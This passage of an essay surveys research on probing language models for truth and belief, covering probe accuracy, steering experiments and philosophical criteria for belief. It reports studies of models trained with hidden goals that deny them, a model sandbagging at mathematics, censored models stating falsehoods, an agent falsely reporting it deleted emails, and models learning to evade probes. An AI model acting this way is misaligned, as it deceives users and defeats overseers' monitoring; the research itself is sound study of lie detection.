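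Their own probe, in the last row, is still a logistic probe. Their main change was to add questions for which the prompt demands the wrong answer, so that the true answer is no longer always the one the prompt asks for. They also added statements about the symbols of chemical elements. This probe's success on the bracket test isn't surprising, because that test checks for the problem that the new data removes. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because the training data contained none of them.

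These changes to the data raised the AUROC under a shared prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. On Kimi K3, the extra capacity and span of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes combined raised the score from 0.89 to 0.98. The tests differ too much to compare these gains directly, but in the first, better training data clearly helped a linear probe without changing the kind of function it computes.

There may be more hidden problems of this sort. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but its AUROC under a shared character prompt was 0.171.

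The experiment also can't show that the new probe detects beliefs, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly. Factual truth and the default belief therefore agree in every test case, and a probe for either would get the same score. Separating them would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

### Whether a role changes the probe's reading

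Probes can also show how far playing a character changes a model's internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used claims that a historical figure would have accepted but that we now know are false. One claim for Charles Darwin was that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They rescaled a logistic truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

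Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the probe's average score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. More thorough character training raised the score by 0.12. After that training, the model also defended these claims 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the lighter fine-tuning.

The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The score rose by 0.28 for statements such as denials of historical atrocities. This result isn't directly comparable with those for the characters, because the statements were different.

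The small change for ordinary role-play fits the idea that a model can play a character without changing its beliefs. But Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text, and their results give some reason for concern. After the lighter fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs averaged 0.43 on the scale, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before it. A probe for truth should have put these claims near 0. Perhaps they scored higher because many respectable texts once asserted them.

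The statements were also in the user's message, so, as von Klinski and colleagues point out, the results don't show that the model would have made the same claims itself.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a case where the role made a large difference. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free customers, the model behaved like the original. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials for enterprise customers, at a false positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal for free customers.

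They suggest that the "free-tier" character in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. Another explanation, based on Chalmers's distinction between active and stored beliefs, is that the weights still hold the goal but nothing in the conversation has activated it. Their probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model whose hidden goal was to underperform at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of that behaviour, which is consistent with the second explanation.

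### Comparing probes with the model's own answers

Models that researchers have trained to lie may be unusually easy to catch. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often wrote falsehoods about the protests but occasionally answered correctly, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge.

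Linear probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions about unrelated facts identified many of the false answers. Casademunt and colleagues tuned the probes slightly for this test by trying ten pairs of instructions and using a few of the sensitive questions to help choose among them.

An even simpler method was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. The model's judgments were nearly as good as those of an uncensored model. The probe was less accurate than this method on Qwen3-32B and about as accurate on a smaller model. Its main advantage was that it needed less computation, because the model didn't have to write a long assessment.

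Hollinsworth and colleagues got a similar result with hidden goals. They asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 for their transformer probe.

In these tests, the models' own answers contain most of the information that the probes find. This supports the view that the models represent their statements as false, because two quite different methods give the same result. It gives less reason to think that probes reveal beliefs we couldn't learn by asking. The comparison could change with a model that lies consistently about its lies. Probes could also fail in that case, because models trained against a probe can learn to evade it.

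### How many lies a probe catches

A probe with an excellent AUROC can still miss most lies at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday computer tasks and put them under pressure, for example with conflicting orders or broken tools. A language model then compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

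They tested a linear probe on 37 runs with false reports of this kind and 295 without. The AUROC was 0.979.

| False alarms per 100 neutral turns | Share of runs with false reports that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 56.8% |
| 5 | 100% |

These percentages are rough because there were only 37 positive cases, and they correspond to 7, 21 and 37 runs. False alarms are counted per turn, while catches are counted per run, and a run had 16 turns on average.

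A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few false reports, because a few high-scoring honest runs barely affect the AUROC but largely determine where we have to set the threshold. Suppose eight of the 295 honest runs scored above 28 of the 37 false reports, and the probe ranked every other pair correctly. It would get only 224 of 10,915 pairs wrong, for an AUROC of 0.979, but a threshold that excluded those eight runs would catch only nine of the false reports.

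The choice of honest examples matters for the same reason. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%, but they measured that rate on ordinary chats unrelated to deception. Honest responses in situations that invite deception are probably harder to tell apart from lies.

How well a threshold works also depends on how often the model lies. The share of runs that the language model judged deceptive ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to about a quarter for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms for Gemini could produce only false alarms for Claude.

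Zhang and colleagues also had no access to the activations of Gemini, the model that wrote the false reports, so they ran its transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. GLM's activations can reflect a mismatch in the transcript between the report and the earlier tool results, but they can't show what Gemini believed when it wrote the report.

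## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

If an uncle's share tips are always wrong, we can forecast prices well by reversing them, but our forecasts won't be his beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that when he buys shares, he goes by his own predictions, not ours. We should therefore look at what he buys to find out what he believes.

A probe's output may be accurate without being the model's credence. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), probing can show that a network encodes some information, but not that the network uses it.

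### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural. Levinstein and Herrmann apply them to truth:

- **Information:** the pattern tells us something about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses the pattern to do its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can be wrong about the property.

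Our reversed tips meet the first condition but fail the second. The third condition excludes mere traces, such as the rings in a tree trunk, which carry information about the tree's age but can't be wrong about it the way a belief can.

These conditions are fairly easy to test for grammar. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If we edit the activation from plural to singular, the preference should flip. Beliefs don't have such a predictable effect on the next word.

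### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria specific to belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree.

A readout is accurate if it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since somebody could train a model on lies, but it is hard to say which falsehoods it would be reasonable for a model to believe after training on much of the internet. They compare the test to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with statements about whether it is raining before trying statements about monetary policy. Accuracy isn't enough, since Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well until somebody tested it on negations.

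Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same credence, because if rewording a sentence changed the reading, we wouldn't know which reading to call the belief. A method that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe can pass this kind of test without tracking truth, as the CCS probes that had learned to detect "not" did.

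Uniformity means that one way of reading beliefs works on every subject. It matters mostly for a practical reason, which is that we want to use the probe on subjects where we don't know the answers. We can test for it by training a probe on some subjects and testing it on others. Marks and Tegmark found a partial failure in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and lined up only in later layers.

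What counts as uniform depends on the available tools. Herrmann and Levinstein would still count beliefs as uniform if those about complex sentences were in later layers than those about simple ones, as long as we had a rule for where to look. This leaves room for richer probes, but it also makes the criterion easier to satisfy by accident. A large enough probe could learn a separate rule for each subject, and its output would look uniform even if nothing inside the model was uniform.

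Finally, "use" means that the model draws on the representation as we would expect it to draw on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. They then imagine pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and asking again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, because that gives some protection, this is evidence that it was using the representation. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found something like our reversed tips.

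The umbrella example works because we can guess what the model is trying to do, but in general we can't. True beliefs help both a model trying to inform us and one trying to deceive us, but the two will write opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein see this as the main obstacle to testing broadly whether a model uses what a probe finds. They drop misrepresentation as a separate condition, reasoning that any model that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value to a claim.

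### How to change an activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, as in the experiment with Chicago and Toronto. The model really produced the copied activation, which makes the test realistic, but the copy brings along everything else that the activation contains. Steering changes less:

1. Run the model on true and false statements and record the activations at one token and layer.
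2. Find a direction $v$ that separates them, for example the difference between the two averages.
3. Run the model on a new statement as far as that layer.
4. Replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards "false".
5. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have written.

In the imaginary model from the discussion of negation, "Paris is in Japan" has the activation (−1, −2), and a probe trained on all four Paris statements finds the direction (2, 0). Adding that direction gives (1, −2), the activation of the true statement "Paris is not in Japan". If later layers use the first number, the model should now treat the original statement as true.

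Unlike a nonlinear probe, a linear probe supplies one vector that we can add to any activation. In the other Paris example, the true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no single vector moves both false statements onto true ones. For example, adding (0, 2) moves "Paris is in Japan" from (1, −1) to (1, 1), where a true statement lies, but it moves "Paris is not in France" from (−1, 1) to (−1, 3), where no statement lies.

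We would have to calculate a separate change for each activation, and there may be several to choose from. For example, we could make "Paris is in Japan" true by changing the second number, which pairs Paris with its own country, or by changing the first, which amounts to inserting a "not". One way to calculate the change is in small steps, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. With a very flexible probe, though, this method may find a change that alters the probe's output but has no effect on the model. If the intervention fails, we can't tell whether the model ignores the property or we made the wrong change.

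Steering in a straight line can also go wrong when the model's representation is curved. The blog post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces an experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B is given a list of whole numbers and predicts the next one. The experiment treats these predictions as the model's credences about the process that generated the list. As one property of that process varies, the activations trace out a curve. In the original experiment, steering along the curve changed the intended property with fewer side effects than steering in a straight line. This matters especially for credences because a direction fitted to clearly true and clearly false statements may not pass through the activations of uncertain ones.

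### Making a model call false statements true

In the best-known test of whether a model uses a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models two statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third to label. They added a probe's direction to the activations over the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. They chose that position because patching had suggested that the model might represent its judgement there. They found most of the directions using statements about other subjects, such as cities.

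They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". Suppose $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and steering raises the latter to 0.3. The NIE is then 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. An NIE of 0 means the steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The NIE for steering the model to label true statements FALSE is calculated the same way. The table gives some of the results.

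| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference-in-means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference-in-means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
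| "Larger than" | Difference-in-means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference-in-means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference-in-means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the logistic directions had far less effect than the difference-in-means ones. So we can't judge from a probe's accuracy whether the model uses the direction the probe finds.

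The earlier example with formality suggests one reason for the gap. The average true statement lies at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0), so adding the difference-in-means step, (2, 0), to the false average gives the true one. Marks and Tegmark scaled every direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. With that scaling, the logistic weights (1, −1) give a step of (1, −1), which moves the average false statement to (0, −1). A true but unusually informal sentence would lie there, so the step changes formality as well as truth. In a real model, a logistic direction could disturb many unrelated features in this way.

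In the 70-billion-parameter model, the logistic directions worked about as well as the others for making the model treat true statements as false. It is harder to explain why adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but weakened their steering in the smaller model.

### Making a model take back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, went beyond having models label statements TRUE or FALSE and studied when models take back, unprompted, an answer they have just given. When asked for a politician born in New York City, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the same model contradicted when questioned separately, so it had the knowledge to correct itself, but it rarely did. On questions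 like the one about politicians, Llama-3.1-8B took back 26% of its wrong answers, and two other small models took back 11% and 13%.

Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect, none of which showed a model taking back an answer. The probes were poor at telling the models' own right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes track a "momentary" belief, which can conflict with what the model knows.

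They then steered the models with a difference-in-means direction from the same pairs, changing only the activations at the last token of the answer. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of all their answers, while pushing towards "correct" made them take back almost none.

Part of the effect was just on when the model stopped writing. Llama normally ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases, which left no room for second thoughts. Steering towards "incorrect" lowered this to 0.2%, and steering towards "correct" raised it to 99%. To remove this effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to go on:

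| Llama-3.1-8B, with "is" added | Share of wrong answers taken back |
|---|---|
| No steering | 57% |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 97% |
| Steered towards "correct" | 32% |

They also used patching to find out how the steering worked. An attention step gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much it contributes, and a value, which is what it contributes. Copying only the steered weights into an unsteered run raised the share from 57% to 59%, but copying only the steered values raised it to 98%. The steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing what later tokens receive from the answer, and hardly at all by making them attend to it more.

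The direction still worked after Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama to admit mistakes. The fine-tuned model took back 85% of its wrong answers, and the old steering vectors could still raise that to 100% or lower it to 28%. In a small test on school mathematics, steering at the token where Llama had made a mistake led it to the right final answer in 20% of cases.

This is better evidence that the model uses what the probe finds than TRUE and FALSE labels are, because the behaviour was absent from the probe's training data and is what we would expect of a model that doubts its answer. Steering towards "incorrect" also made the model take back correct answers about as often as wrong ones. This fits too, since a false belief should affect a model's behaviour as much as a true one.

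But the probe did badly on accuracy. Yang and Jia had selected questions on which each model had the relevant knowledge, and Herrmann and Levinstein would expect a belief probe to be right on these. Chalmers's distinction between active and stored beliefs could explain the errors, since the fact about Clinton's birthplace could be in the weights without having become active. The direction might instead track how committed the model is to its answer, and someone can be committed to an answer without believing it. Beliefs that change from one question to the next are also unlike most human beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, partly because philosophers disagree about how stable human beliefs must be.

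### Linear probes against all four criteria

The most direct test of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal is by Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Their results differ by criterion:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
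| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Truth directions were consistent across subjects when the training data were diverse |

The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that they fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief if it plays enough of the role of a belief.

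Coherence, the weakest result, may also be the least directly tested. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes and by testing probes across data sets. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. Such a probe could still give a sentence and its paraphrase different scores. Testing across data sets can reveal this problem if the sets differ in wording or logical form, but if they differ mainly in subject, it is closer to a test of uniformity.

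The uniformity condition also matters because, as Ying and colleagues warned, a probe trained on many subjects at once may add together several specialised directions.

### Have richer probes passed the same tests?

Nobody appears to have put a nonlinear or attention probe through all four tests. The closest precedent for testing use is in Othello, where interventions with a nonlinear probe worked almost as well as interventions with linear ones. But the nonlinear probe was probably converting the model's "mine" and "yours" into colours. An intervention through a richer probe can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't represent the property in the probe's terms, because changing the colours that the probe decodes also changes the "mine" and "yours" that the model uses.

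Attention probes are easier to test, because they usually have a linear readout that researchers can add to activations like any other direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a direction with two ordinary ones, again using a normalised indirect effect. In one of its deception tests, the results were:

| Direction | Strength −2 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
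|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | −0.23 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| Logistic | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Attention probe | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The attention probe's direction did better than the logistic probe's, which pushed the wrong way at −2, but worse than the simple difference between averages. This was a single test, of deception rather than truth. It also didn't test the attention probe's choice of tokens, which is what makes the probe richer. Researchers could test that choice by steering only the tokens the probe weights heavily, and then only those it gives little or no weight.

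Richer probes might do better on accuracy and perhaps on uniformity, because they are more flexible. But they make it harder to test whether the model uses what they find, because it is harder to know what to change in the model. I therefore expect that the most accurate probe will often not be the easiest one to test for use.

 

### What successful steering proves

Steering shows that changing an activation along a direction changes the output. It doesn't follow that the model normally relies on that direction, or that the direction represents truth.

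A large enough push can move activations to values they never reach on their own, and the later layers' response may then reveal little about ordinary processing. Marks and Tegmark limited this problem by making each push about as large as the natural gap between the activations for true and false statements. Yang and Jia chose layers and strengths by hand, looking for settings that worked with as little disruption as possible.

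A harder problem is that a direction can combine several features. In the first Paris example, a probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction (2, 4), which combines truth with whether the city and country belong together. Adding it to "Paris is in Japan" gives (1, 2), the activation of "Paris is in France". The model should then answer "true" whether its later layers use the first number or only the second. The feature that lets the probe classify well could therefore be different from the one that lets it steer the model.

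The last row of Marks and Tegmark's table suggests that this can happen in practice. The direction found from probable and improbable text was a poor guide to truth across their data sets, but adding it moved false statements roughly 70% of the way to TRUE in both models. They suggest that this worked because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. But including negated statements about cities in the training data, which weakens the link between truth and probability, made the difference-in-means directions steer better. We wouldn't expect that if the steering worked only through probability.

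Even a representation that the model clearly uses may not be a belief. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They trace this to a shared slot that holds the colour and a router that selects whose colour to read. When they swapped the part of the activations that carried Anna's belief into the answer about reality, that answer moved 87% to 95% of the way towards Anna's colour, depending on the model.

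The slot seems to hold a colour without recording whether it is Anna's view or the truth. So the swap alone doesn't show that we changed what the model believes about the cup. The slot passes a simple test of use, but it lacks the attitude that would make it a belief.

Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the model may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere or may have used the activation before the layer we changed. Removing a direction and checking whether performance drops can show that the model depends on it, but a second copy would hide that effect as well.

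Use is also the only one of the four criteria that depends on what the model does, so if the test of use is weak, the case for belief rests on probe readings. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such internal methods are too fragile on their own and that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

A more demanding test would steer one belief and check several behaviours that should change in different ways. Suppose we tell a model to lie and ask whether Paris is in France. It believes that it is, so it writes "no". If the probe's direction represents that belief, pushing it towards "false" should make the lying model switch to "yes" and an honest model switch to "no". If the direction only represents the planned answer, the same push should leave the lying model at "no".

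## Doubts about whether there is a belief to find

Some philosophers and linguists would deny that a probe had found a belief even if it passed all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests perfectly. They base their doubts on what a language model is, or on what a belief is, so a more accurate probe wouldn't resolve them.

### Can a word predictor judge anything?

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they reproduce patterns from their training text without understanding it. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that we shouldn't describe current models as believing or knowing things. On this view, a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has estimated which word is likely to come next without judging whether the sentence is true.

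Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system can track truth as a means to prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a physics textbook, whose text is easier to predict with some internal grasp of physics. They also think the parrot argument would count against human thinking, which relies heavily on recognising patterns too. Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The models received only the sequences, but their activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was.

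Another doubt is whether a system that has only encountered words can represent the world. Bender and Koller imagined two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph, and a clever octopus that taps the cable and learns to imitate them. One of the people describes a catapult she has just invented. The sceptic says the octopus can't represent the catapult, because it has only ever encountered words. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view of the octopus, but they argue that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produces the text it receives. They also point out that many current models process images as well as text.

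Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that models may represent the world but argue that the representations in a model trained only to predict text aren't beliefs, even when they are true. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The model's internal states do their job if they improve its predictions, so a simple but false picture of the world would have no defect if it predicted the text best.

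Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to every model. Developers usually train chatbots further on human ratings, and if the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. But raters can reward only what looks true to them, so the new standard may be closer to convincing the raters than to being true.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, whether a state is a belief depends partly on how the model was trained, which a probe can't detect from an activation. On this account, Llama-3.1-70B might have no beliefs while its instruction-tuned version has some, even though Bao and colleagues' truth probes did nearly as well on the base model as on the tuned one.

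The argument may also rule out human beliefs. Natural selection favored true beliefs in our ancestors only as far as they helped them survive and reproduce. If humans have beliefs despite that history, it isn't obvious why training on prediction should prevent a language model from having them.

### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein survey what philosophers have required of a mental representation and argue that language models meet each condition:

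| Condition | What it requires | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Probes recover the Othello board |
| Causal power | Those states affect behaviour | Editing the board representation changes the predicted moves |
| Reasoning | The states combine roughly as thoughts do | A small model first memorised sums, then learned a general method for them |
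| Structure | Relations between the states mirror relations between things | Given colour codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could work out codes for blues |
| Selection | A selective process gave the states their function | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

The evidence on whether language models have beliefs is mixed. For example, models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Some of the conditions for belief are also matters of degree, and even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet a few of them slightly.

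Meeting all five conditions would still not be enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they think the evidence that language models have these is inconclusive.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

According to interpretivism, which Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationism, someone believes that rain is coming if that belief, together with suitable desires, best explains what they do, such as packing an umbrella, cancelling a picnic and bringing in the washing. Under dispositionalism, a closely related theory, believing that rain is coming means being disposed to act as if it is. Neither theory requires a particular state inside the head. If either is right, a probe can provide evidence of a belief but can't establish whether the model has it without evidence from behaviour.

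Language models now produce much more behaviour to interpret. Coding agents split tasks into parts, write and test software, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agent's goals, a new session usually begins without memory of the last one, and training may have produced a mix of habits instead of a coherent set of desires.

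They consider instability potentially the most serious threat. Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess and an agent writing poetry needn't share any goals. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different people different things without believing what it says. If the second reply is right, conflicting answers are evidence of lying, and we have a strong reason to look inside the model.

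Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour. They compare probing to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would not lead anyone to conclude that flight exists. Their main example of what a probe could miss is the difference between belief and acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as a good enough basis for acting, whether or not you believe it. A hiker may believe that an old bridge is safe but plan as if it weren't, because a fall would be fatal. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes.

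A representation of either kind could be accurate, fairly coherent, present across subjects and used by the model. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to tell the two kinds apart, and that designing a suitable data set would be a research project in itself. The task doesn't look impossible, though. Researchers could keep the evidence in a prompt fixed, vary what depends on the answer, and check whether a probe's output changes. If it did, the probe would probably be detecting something more like acceptance. This experiment would vary the context, as Friedman and Duede recommend, but it would still need a probe.

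They also mention the view that beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can believe something in one setting and not in another. On this view, a model might have beliefs and still fail a test of coherence.

### More than one interpretation

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour might fit several interpretations of what it believes and wants. If a model says that the capital of France is Lyon, it may believe this and want to inform us, or it may believe that the capital is Paris and want to mislead us. Observing more of its behaviour would usually show which is true. But *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies an older worry, from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could fit all the evidence equally well. If so, there might be no unique list of beliefs to recover, and what we found would depend partly on which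 interpretation we chose.

Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from. Chalmers contrasts this with David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. We can get close to Lewis's starting point with a language model because we can inspect its weights and activations. This evidence rules out interpretations that fit the model's answers but not its internal workings, though it may not leave exactly one interpretation.

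If two interpretations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone who only wants to forecast what a model will do can use either. Choosing between them is a more serious problem for someone who claims to have discovered what the model really believes.

The contents of some beliefs may also depend on facts outside the model. Many philosophers accept Hilary Putnam's argument that "water" would refer to a different liquid on a planet where something else filled the seas, even for a speaker whose internal states were just like ours. Probing those internal states couldn't show which liquid the word referred to. Chalmers thinks interpreters can include facts about the environment when they know them, and otherwise use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That seems good enough for most practical purposes.

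### Whose belief is it?

Language models have to keep track of what many people think, so a probe may find a belief that isn't the model's. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied this with linear probes on 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then true, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap. As in the earlier experiment on Mistral-7B, separate probes predicted the beliefs of the protagonist and of an all-knowing "oracle".

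The oracle probes were almost perfect, reaching 95% accuracy even on a model with 70 million parameters. The protagonist probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning for chat helped the smaller models most, raising accuracy by up to 29 percentage points on Llama-2-7B.

The probes for Noor's beliefs were also fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered their accuracy, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement was about the end of the story didn't help. The oracle probes' accuracy stayed at about 95% or above.

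Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, and these scored at chance, as any such probe would on new stories. Their steering results are stronger evidence that the models use something related to perspective. With a difference-in-means direction added, Llama-2-70B was right both when the protagonist saw the change and when she didn't on 95% of stories, up from 78%.

Bortoletto and colleagues call the oracle's view the model's own belief, but the labels record only what is true in the story, so they don't show that the model holds the oracle's view in any way that it doesn't also hold Noor's.

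Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out in more detail how a model answers questions about characters. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Llama-3-70B-Instruct appears to answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" as follows:

1. It gives each character, object and drink a marker for whether it came first or second.
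2. At the word "beer", it stores the markers for Bob and the bottle next to the marker for the drink.
3. At the end of the question, it collects the markers for Bob and the bottle again. Attention matches these with the stored copies and brings back the marker for "first drink".
4. It uses that marker to find the word "beer".

Steps 3 and 4 are called lookbacks because a later token retrieves information stored at an earlier one. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, another lookback adds Carla's actions to what Bob knows.

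Prakash and colleagues tested the account by patching activations between stories. One story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". Another used new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and objects, and its right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the final token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. At those layers, the activation therefore seems to have carried "the first drink" and not yet the name of a drink.

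This is good evidence that the model follows a systematic method, at least on simple stories that it answers correctly. But it apparently assembles Bob's belief when a question requires it. A probe that read only the word "beer" might find the parts of that belief but not the complete proposition. Matching the markers also involves multiplying numbers at different tokens, which a linear probe can't do.

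### What would make a belief the model's own?

We could follow von Klinski and colleagues and take the model's beliefs to be what it says as an ordinary assistant. However, the assistant is arguably one more character, which developers trained the model to play. Choosing it may be sensible for safety, since it is the character most users meet, but that doesn't show that the assistant's beliefs have a special place inside the model.

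A better sign that a belief is the model's own might be its influence on what the model writes for other characters. Suppose a model writes about Marie, who wrongly thinks that the capital has moved to Lyon and goes there to visit parliament. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to predict that she won't find it. No character in the scene believes that parliament is in Paris, but that belief affects what happens to her. If the same representation affected stories, advice and lies on many subjects, we would have some reason to call it the model's own. A single story can't show this, because a novel may have its own facts. If no representation had this broad an influence, the model might have no view of its own on the matter, only the views of the characters it represents.

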